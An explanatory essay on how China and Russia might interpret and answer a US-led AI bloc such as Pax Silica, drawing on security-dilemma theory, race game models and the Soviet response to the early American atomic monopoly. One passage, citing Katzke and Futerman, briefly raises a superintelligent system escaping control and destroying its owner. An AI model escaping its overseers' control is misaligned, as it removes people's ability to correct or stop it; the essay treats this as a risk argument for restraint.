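# How rival states would read and respond to a democratic bloc pursuing AI dominance

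## The idea of a democratic AI bloc and the states outside it

A democratic AI bloc is a US-led group of states that pools chips, money and policy to stay ahead of China and Russia in AI. American researchers, former officials and company leaders have proposed versions of it since 2024. Parts of it now exist under the name Pax Silica, though some members are not democracies. Advocates expect advanced AI to remake military and economic power, and they want states they trust to develop it first. China and Russia, the main rival states, have to judge how such a lead would affect them and how they can respond. They can draw on what advocates have written and what governments have done, which differ a good deal.

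### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running huge quantities of data through them and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the models perform well. This takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Strategists care about compute because only a few countries can supply it. The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe wrote in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make them. A government that controls part of this supply chain can keep chips from a rival through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. Weights are harder to restrict because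 they are only a file. If a developer publishes them, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with the hardware can run and modify it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Definitions of AGI vary. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research group Forethought, defines it as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for systems that reach or begin to exceed the upper limits of human ability in most cognitive domains.

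The most ambitious case for a bloc rests on the further claim that superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder defeat or coerce every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. This forecast may be wrong, but it may still shape a rival state's behaviour if its leaders believe it, or believe that Washington does.

### What the advocates propose

Four texts from 2024 contain most of the strategy. The starkest is *Situational Awareness*, a manuscript that former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner released on 4 June, as Lawfare reported. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological gap of the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and suffered 292 deaths. He writes that a lead of a couple of years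 "would mean complete dominance". He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of small drones could disable them.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recommends an "entente strategy", the best-known name for the plan. He takes the term from a then forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and would offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot). Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when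 the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American interests and reports that others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

The remaining two texts are milder. O'Keefe wants the United States and its allies to use their hold on the chip supply to set rules. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and stop non-members from acquiring high-risk systems. The proposal does not include military superiority. Zelikow and colleagues, whose group includes former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny, then president of RAND, take no position on how near AGI is. They want "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Their coalition would assess what hostile states could do with AI and prepare countermeasures, work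 they describe as defensive.

Even the defensive version includes work that a suspicious rival could read as hostile. Zelikow and colleagues propose that the coalition learn what an enemy might build by working with models designed, trained and "tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They call this a "morally challenging necessity". An intelligence service in Beijing or Moscow that detected such work would have trouble telling it apart from a weapons programme.

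Aschenbrenner and Amodei also disagree about how to use a lead. Aschenbrenner wants time to make AI systems safe. He argues that the United States could slow down for six months during its AI build-up if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead. He would also use the lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Amodei's aim is more openly political. He wants a growing circle of countries to support the coalition's promotion of democracy, and he hopes democracies can offer information and AI services that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor".

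That hope is hard to reconcile with what Aschenbrenner would tell China. He would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win". China would accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs. He wants to make the offer partly to avert the "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects that a losing side might make. Under Amodei's bargain, adversaries would "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits, once isolation has left them no better choice. A Chinese official who read both would see that Aschenbrenner promises to leave the Communist Party alone, while Amodei proposes to get uncensored AI past its controls. If the United States did hold complete dominance, little beyond its own restraint would make it keep the promise.

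O'Keefe and the Zelikow group are more open to including non-democracies. O'Keefe does not settle whether membership should be for democracies only, and he concedes that his scheme would be seriously weakened without China if China builds its own chip industry. Zelikow and colleagues picture a small, closed circle for defence work, a larger group of suppliers, and a wider community for scientific exchange. They would welcome China into the suppliers' group if it set up an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models.

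Amodei kept to this harder line in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* restated the plan in more detail: coalition members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another with AI. He allows that the whole world might eventually join, but otherwise wants democracies in position "to contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression". He suggests that a country three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. A month earlier, his company had published *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), which urges policies to lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

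None of these texts is government policy, but foreign analysts could understandably treat them as one school of thought with access to power, because the people involved overlap. Amodei's 2026 essay thanks Matheny and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, two of Zelikow's three co-authors.

### What exists in 2026

The nearest thing to a bloc is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI models, chips and critical minerals. The name follows *Pax Romana*, and Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* notes that Rome doubled in size by conquest during that peace. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the founding declaration on 12 December 2025 with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. Qatar and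 the United Arab Emirates joined later. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group after a second summit in June 2026.

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that the framework's members gain access to shared investment opportunities, and that Washington steers them towards joint projects and coordinated export controls. The framework is not binding. Bean lists critics' complaints that it is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

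The same summit produced a looser text, signed by thirty-five countries and regions. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, and it is commonly called the AI Opportunity Statement. Its signatories affirm a "shared vision" and "the principles of trusted partnership". Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) lists the practical contents: regulation that favours innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, cooperation on chip supply, wider access to compute, and a promise to explore exporting AI technology together. The statement has no mutual defence clause of the kind Amodei wants.

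In November 2026 ten of the Pax Silica states signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They plan five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports a proposed fund of $250 million and open questions about who will finance and monitor it. The funding proposed so far is much smaller than the trillions Aschenbrenner had expected Congress to appropriate.

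The proposals call for a democratic bloc, and Aschenbrenner warned against building data centres "in dictatorships that offer easy money". But several members of Pax Silica are not democracies. Qatar and the UAE, both monarchies, belong to its inner group of ten. Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state with large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need, joined in June 2026. It then joined China's rival framework too, which prompted American officials to draft a letter telling partners to choose between them. Pax Silica selects members for their minerals, capital, energy and chipmaking skill, so a rival could fairly conclude that they share an interest in supply more than a form of government.

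The allies also have no joint project to build AGI as of December 2026, and private companies still develop America's frontier models. *The Project*, a later chapter of Aschenbrenner's manuscript, forecast a government-run AGI effort by 2027 or 2028 and a tight alliance modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposed a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would begin with a pilot project.

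### American chip controls on China

Export controls are the only part of the strategy that the United States has put into binding law. They predate all the texts above and have developed unevenly.

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department required licences for the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment to make them.
- October 2023: The department widened the rules to catch chips that the American company Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the earlier limits.
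- December 2024: It added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered chip exports to nearly every country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes its three groups of countries, with close allies almost unrestricted at one end and arms-embargoed states, China and Russia among them, at the other.
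- April to July 2025: The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and then said it would allow them again. In May, between those two decisions, it abandoned the diffusion rule just before the rule was due to take effect.
- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Helberg defended the approval of some Nvidia exports in the same briefing in which he promoted Pax Silica, as reported in Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.
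- May and June 2026: Anthropic complained that the law restricted the sale of chips and left Chinese companies free to rent them in data centres abroad. Amodei backed two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter controls.

This record can be read as containment, given the three years of tightening, or as ordinary commercial bargaining, given the H20 and the H200.

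### Where the three powers stand

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind and publish the best open-weight models. The gap in compute is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. The figure also compares only the two manufacturers' output, so it excludes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years, which is longer than the current American lead in models. Russia has no developer near the frontier, and Anthropic calls China the only country besides the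 United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing it. Russia therefore faces a contest between two stronger AI powers, while it has a large nuclear arsenal but few advanced chips.

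## Why a bid for a lead can look like a threat: the security dilemma

China and Russia cannot observe what the bloc would do with a lead in AI. They can observe its chip controls, data centres and essays about military superiority, but a bloc might produce all of these whether it wanted only protection or wanted to dominate. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild.

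### How defensive steps cause alarm

In Jervis's account, no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so each state has to provide for its own safety, and many of the ways it can do so also give it the power to hurt others. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade. Between the world wars Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, but Jervis argues that British policy made Japan less secure whatever the British wanted. An AI lead raises the same problem, since models good enough to protect the bloc's armies and networks would probably be good enough to threaten China's.

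Governments often fail to see how threatening their own actions can look. When a Senate committee questioned US Secretary of State Dean Acheson in 1949 about the treaty that founded NATO, he replied that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate how a government that assumes its good intentions are obvious will treat an objection as proof that the objector has bad ones. An American official who considers Pax Silica plainly defensive could likewise take a Chinese protest about it as a sign of bad intentions and conclude that China needs watching more closely.

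### Whether AI favours the attacker

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Together, these factors give four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors and gain by striking first. | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be safe at once. |
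| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Europe before the First World War came close to the top left corner. Its leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they recruited allies early, reacted sharply to each other's arms spending and raced to mobilise once war seemed likely. Trenches and machine guns turned out to favour the defender, but by then the leaders had already acted on their belief. Leaders' expectations of what AI will do in a war therefore matter as well as what it can do.

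The political scientist James Fearon guesses that AI may well help the defender on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance and targeting should hurt them more (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). The effect on cyber conflict is harder to predict. If both sides can get into each other's systems, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work, and Fearon thinks this might mildly discourage war. But if only one side could clear out the other's intrusions and disable the other's command networks, it would gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while. A bloc that seeks a lead of a year or two is trying to gain something like this one-sided advantage.

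Nuclear weapons complicate the test because they reverse what usually counts as offensive and defensive. Nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so each side stays safe by keeping enough weapons to retaliate after being hit. Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Anything that protects a population from retaliation therefore counts as offensive, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can attack. This includes missile defences and the means to hunt submarines. It also includes the sensors that Aschenbrenner expects will locate submarines and mobile launchers, even if Americans wanted them only to keep their cities safe.

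Fearon doubts that AI could deliver such a result. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, through thousands of uncertain steps that no one can rehearse under real conditions. The defender can add decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. This is a good argument against expecting a decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power. But Fearon accepts that a partial improvement in one side's chances would push the other to adjust its forces, and that these adjustments could themselves be dangerous.

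Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is, and advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. Several of the bloc's advocates have oversold it. Even a Russian or Chinese planner who finds Fearon more convincing than Aschenbrenner has to plan for the possibility that American leaders believe Aschenbrenner.

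### Whether outsiders can tell defence from attack

Other states can tell what some military preparations are for. A line of forts, for example, can hold off an invader but cannot occupy a neighbour. When defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor gives warning because it has to build something that a peaceful state would not need.

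A frontier data centre reveals much less. Its chips can train a model that designs medicines and may also find software flaws, which a government can repair in its own systems or exploit in someone else's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, and both are so deeply embedded in a modern state that a proper inspection would expose military and commercial secrets. They expect AI to also make weapons that outsiders can now recognise harder to identify. For example, an uncrewed warship needs no living quarters, so it could pass for a cargo vessel.

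In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because no economy would yet depend on an unfinished system. They concede that the exception would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that a company that only wants to sell access to its models would build the same kind of huge data centre as a state bidding for superintelligence. Beijing could confirm from satellite images that the data centre exists, but not what its owners will do with the model.

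A rival may learn more about American motives from export controls than from data centres. Jervis observes that a new railway or port alarms other states most when it has no commercial value, because only a military motive then explains it. Chip controls cost American companies sales, so a rival cannot easily attribute them to a commercial motive. The United States later approved sales of H20 and H200 chips, which makes this inference less clear.

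Rivals can also treat the size of the lead a state demands as evidence of its intentions. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States would accept only 60. The Japanese spokesman said his country took the difference as a sign that the Americans wanted to keep the option of attacking. Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because states underestimate how much they menace others. Still, a published aim of leading by 12 to 24 months gives rivals reason to ask what the extra margin is for.

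AI therefore fails the second test fairly clearly, but whether it passes the first is still unclear. If Fearon is right, the contest belongs in the milder top right corner of the table. Leaders who believe in a decisive advantage will place it in the top left and act accordingly.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Much of the argument over whether to race depends on whether a state would rather race while its rival holds back or have both hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it. In that game, each state does best by racing while the other holds back, and it also does better by racing if the other races. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if both had held back.

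In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. Jervis calls this by its older name, the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but may chase a rabbit if he doubts the others.

The table gives illustrative payoffs to one state. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, and the trust dilemma uses the same payoffs with the top two swapped.

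| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| The state races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| The state holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman derive the trust dilemma from two premises that the case for racing already requires. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They do not defend either premise, but aim to show that anyone who accepts both should fear the race.

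If both premises hold, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader could avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and the leader does not need to beat it. The leader might keep the project secret, but the data centres would probably be too large to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expects to win the race, but a race that close would leave no spare time for safety.

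Even if the leader succeeds in building a system that could overpower the world's armies, that system could destroy its owner if it escaped control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which would also make the system hardest to control. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an informed state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

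### How much trust restraint requires

Preferring restraint is not enough to make it sensible. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. With the illustrative payoffs for the trust dilemma, the expected values are:

- Holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Holding back is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, so *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, must be at least 2/3. A state that puts this probability at 60 per cent will race, even though it would prefer that neither state did.

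Now suppose that the payoff for being left behind is −10 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 14*p* − 10, and the threshold rises to 12/13, about 0.92. Jervis considers the harm from being exploited the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. He cites the American debate over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union go ahead for a time, while supporters replied that if the Russians got it first "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

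Jervis adds that losing is worse when two states have very different values, because the loser may have to live under the winner's. This applies directly to a bloc that defines itself as democratic. Amodei hopes to get information past the controls of autocracies, so the Chinese Communist Party could fear for its rule as well as for China's borders.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about the threshold. They argue that states could cooperate even with quite imperfect means of checking on each other, because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint. Their table describes a trust dilemma only if the payoffs are read in this order: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for being left behind. On that reading, the threshold is only 1/9.

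But if a lead gives a decisive advantage, being left behind is also terrible, and their table hardly reflects that. The threshold stays low only if a race is nearly as bad as losing one. For example, if being left behind has a payoff of −10 and mutual racing has a payoff of −8, the threshold drops back from 12/13 to 2/3. Much of the case for restraint depends on persuading governments that a race would be nearly disastrous for everyone in it.

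Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that would not be persuaded. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It decides to build superintelligence because it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control.

Analysts can also prejudge the answer by leaving out an option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did. Arguments that assume China will race also leave out the possibility that neither side races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a state can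 influence what its opponent does.

### What a rival can infer from chip controls

Trust in these games is a probability, so a rival can revise it as evidence comes in. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Take a rival that starts at 0.5, an even chance that the bloc seeks only security and an even chance that it seeks hegemony. It then sees the bloc impose chip controls. It thinks that a security-seeker would do this with probability 0.6 and a hegemon with probability 0.9. All these numbers are illustrative. The chance that the bloc seeks only security becomes:

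(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4

The rival's reasoning here is sound and unbiased. It thinks a peaceful bloc would probably adopt controls, but that a hegemon would be even more likely to, so it trusts the bloc less after seeing them. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd used a formal model of an arms race to show that military build-ups can provoke fear even among rational, unbiased states. Earlier writers had often blamed psychological bias for this suspicion.

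The drop matters because even the milder version of the game requires *p* to be at least 2/3. If only a security-seeking bloc would ever hold back, the rival can set *p* no higher than 0.4. The rival's trust was already below 2/3 before it saw the controls, and it would have had to start at 0.75 to end at exactly 2/3.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. A rival that thinks any frightened state would restrict chips might put both probabilities at 0.9, and it would then learn nothing from the controls. In Kydd's model, each state is unsure both what the other wants and how much the other fears it. Chinese leaders who cannot imagine that Americans are afraid of China will make the same mistake Acheson made and read the controls as a bid for hegemony.

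Misreadings can also persist. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) contrasts public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, with private ones, which lead to conflict traps. A bloc that does not know how Beijing has interpreted a measure has little chance of correcting a misreading.

### If the rival is expansionist

The argument so far assumes that the rival would be content with safety. Jervis uses the term "spiral model" for the process in which such states frighten each other into competition, and Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. The main alternative is the deterrence model, in which conflict starts when an aggressor doubts its opponent's strength or will. Firmness prevents war in the deterrence model but makes it more likely in the spiral model,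 so a government that acts on the wrong model raises the risk of war.

The political scientist Randall Schweller objects that theorists of the security dilemma assume away the states that cause most of the trouble, those that want to expand. If China or Russia is such a state, the bloc is right to see a threat, there is no misunderstanding to clear up, and restraint would hand the rival a lead. Kydd's *Arms Races and Arms Control* also models this hawkish view, and traces arms races to a real conflict of interest combined with uncertainty.

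Jervis accepts that mistaking an aggressor for a state with limited aims is a real danger. He writes that many British leaders of the 1930s believed Hitler had only limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it helped to destroy Europe.

The objection is hard to answer because it does not require certainty about the rival. The threshold applies to the bloc as well. Assuming an expansionist rival would always race, the bloc would race under the milder payoffs if it put the chance that China is expansionist above one in three. If being left behind has a payoff of −10, that threshold falls to one in thirteen. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about the United States, and they could treat the published phrase "robust military superiority" as evidence that it is expansionist.

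Katzke and Futerman have a partial reply. A greedy state also wants to survive, so it too should hold back if racing is likely to end in war or loss of control. But they assume that states put security first. A state that values conquest highly might accept the risk, and it would then face a prisoner's dilemma again instead of a trust dilemma.

Observers can learn little from AI programmes about which model fits, because a frightened China and an expansionist China would both subsidise chipmakers, build data centres and train AI for military use. They have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as how each state treats its neighbours, and that evidence may well be mixed, since a government can be both ambitious and afraid.

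### Whether democracies are easier to read

A bloc of democracies may be less alarming to outsiders, who can follow its debates and see that it means no harm. Jervis notes that coalitions of roughly equal states usually defend the existing order, since fear holds them together better than the hope of gain, and that a single dominant nation has led most great campaigns of conquest. Mueller suggests that even a multinational AI project without China might reassure Beijing somewhat if its members seemed likely to restrain Washington. But this bloc is far from a coalition of equals, because so much of its AI and chip policy is American, and some of its members are not democracies.

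Openness also helps only if what it reveals is reassuring. Jervis thought that Soviet beliefs about the value of nuclear superiority came partly from the American strategic debate, which suggests that foreign governments read such material. In the AI debate they can read O'Keefe on sharing benefits, but also Amodei on an "eternal 1991", which Katzke and Futerman single out as giving China and Russia clear reason to worry. Mueller expects foreign audiences to pick out whatever fits their existing suspicions.

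An open debate also reveals more about the range of opinion than about future policy. Jervis's point that leaders cannot bind their successors applies especially to democracies, which replace their leaders regularly. When the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, Beijing could not have learned from it that the next administration would drop it within months.

Finally, the bloc may not stay open while it pursues a lead. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to make development secretive, with little public oversight, and they doubt that liberal democracy would survive the concentration of power that success would bring. A rival that trusted the bloc because of its open politics would have to consider whether those politics would last once the bloc had its lead.

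## How the Soviet Union answered the American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, and Soviet leaders saw themselves as the target. This is the closest historical parallel to a bloc with a lead in AI. The United States offered to give up its monopoly on its own terms, and the Soviet Union had to judge the offer while preparing its response to the monopoly. Historians have studied American policy in these years far more than Soviet policy, but they do have some of the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

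### What Stalin knew and when he acted

Soviet intelligence had been following the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, for years when President Truman mentioned the new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Stalin had restarted Soviet nuclear research in September 1942, after the German invasion had halted it. His decree, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1942), gave the Academy of Sciences until 1 April 1943 to report on whether a uranium bomb was possible. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry*, spies in Britain and later in the United States sent so much material that Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, had a clear grasp of American progress. One of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the Manhattan Project.

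Stalin had received accurate reports about the Manhattan Project for years, but he did not treat the bomb as urgent until the Americans used it. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he created a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police. The edict, *On a Special Committee Under the GKO's Auspices* (1945), also put Beria in charge of all atomic intelligence, and a history published by the Wilson Center describes the committee's authority as practically unlimited. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, David Holloway, the Stanford political scientist who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, attributes the change of pace to the Soviet leadership's belief that the bombing was directed against the Soviet Union.

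The scientists then copied what they could. On 21 June 1946 the government ordered a design bureau to build two bombs, one modelled on the American plutonium device and the other on the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima (*On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946)). German specialists also helped, including the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, whose personnel file Russia's state nuclear company released in 2025 (The Moscow Times, *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (2025)).

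Some of the help came from the US government, which published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period's lessons for governing such technologies, note that General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's security-minded director, had supported publication. He wanted to justify the project's large cost and set a clear limit on what officials could tell the public, and he wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets. He later cut a reference to an unexpected fault in the American reactors from the second edition, but Soviet officials found the reference by comparing the two editions.

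The historian Vladislav Zubok, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, estimates that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one, even though the Soviets were copying the American bomb.

### The hard line in London

The first diplomatic test of the monopoly came at the London meeting of foreign ministers in September 1945. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more flexible. But Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, refused to give way over the postwar governments of Romania and Bulgaria, and the meeting ended without agreement.

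Without a bomb of its own, the Soviet Union had good reason to be stubborn in the weeks after Hiroshima. If Molotov had made concessions then, the Americans would have learned that the bomb produced them and relied on it again in the next dispute. Moscow saw little risk in refusing as long as it judged that the United States would not start a war over the Balkans. Henry Stimson, the outgoing US secretary of war, warned Truman that negotiating with the weapon on display would deepen Soviet distrust.

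The refusal had some success. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Byrnes had been hawkish about the bomb, but accepted a cooperative plan once he realised that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. In December he took a staged plan for international control to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. But the quarrels over Romania, Poland, Germany and later Iran also reduced American trust in the Soviet Union, and by the time Washington had a detailed offer, it was less willing to be generous.

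### The American offer and the Soviet reply

A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy in March 1946. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors could never reliably police national atomic industries. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Any national plant doing such work would then be illegal, and its existence would be a clear warning. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet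 Union.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had no wish to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, to present the plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but demanded swift punishment for violators, saying "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that the Security Council would have little time for debate, because he estimated that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

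Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had also had the United States give up its bombs late in the process, but Baruch's version began with a survey of uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process, having given up very little.

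Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Set up the Authority and survey raw materials | Ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| **American bombs** | Disposed of once control works | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Checking** | Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the rest | Committees under the Security Council |
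| **Punishment** | International, without a veto | Under each state's own laws, with the Council veto intact |

Each plan required the other side to make itself vulnerable first. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories under Baruch's plan while the United States still had bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The Soviet Union was in fact building them, and its government ordered the two copied designs two days after Gromyko spoke. The United States also continued its program, exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July.

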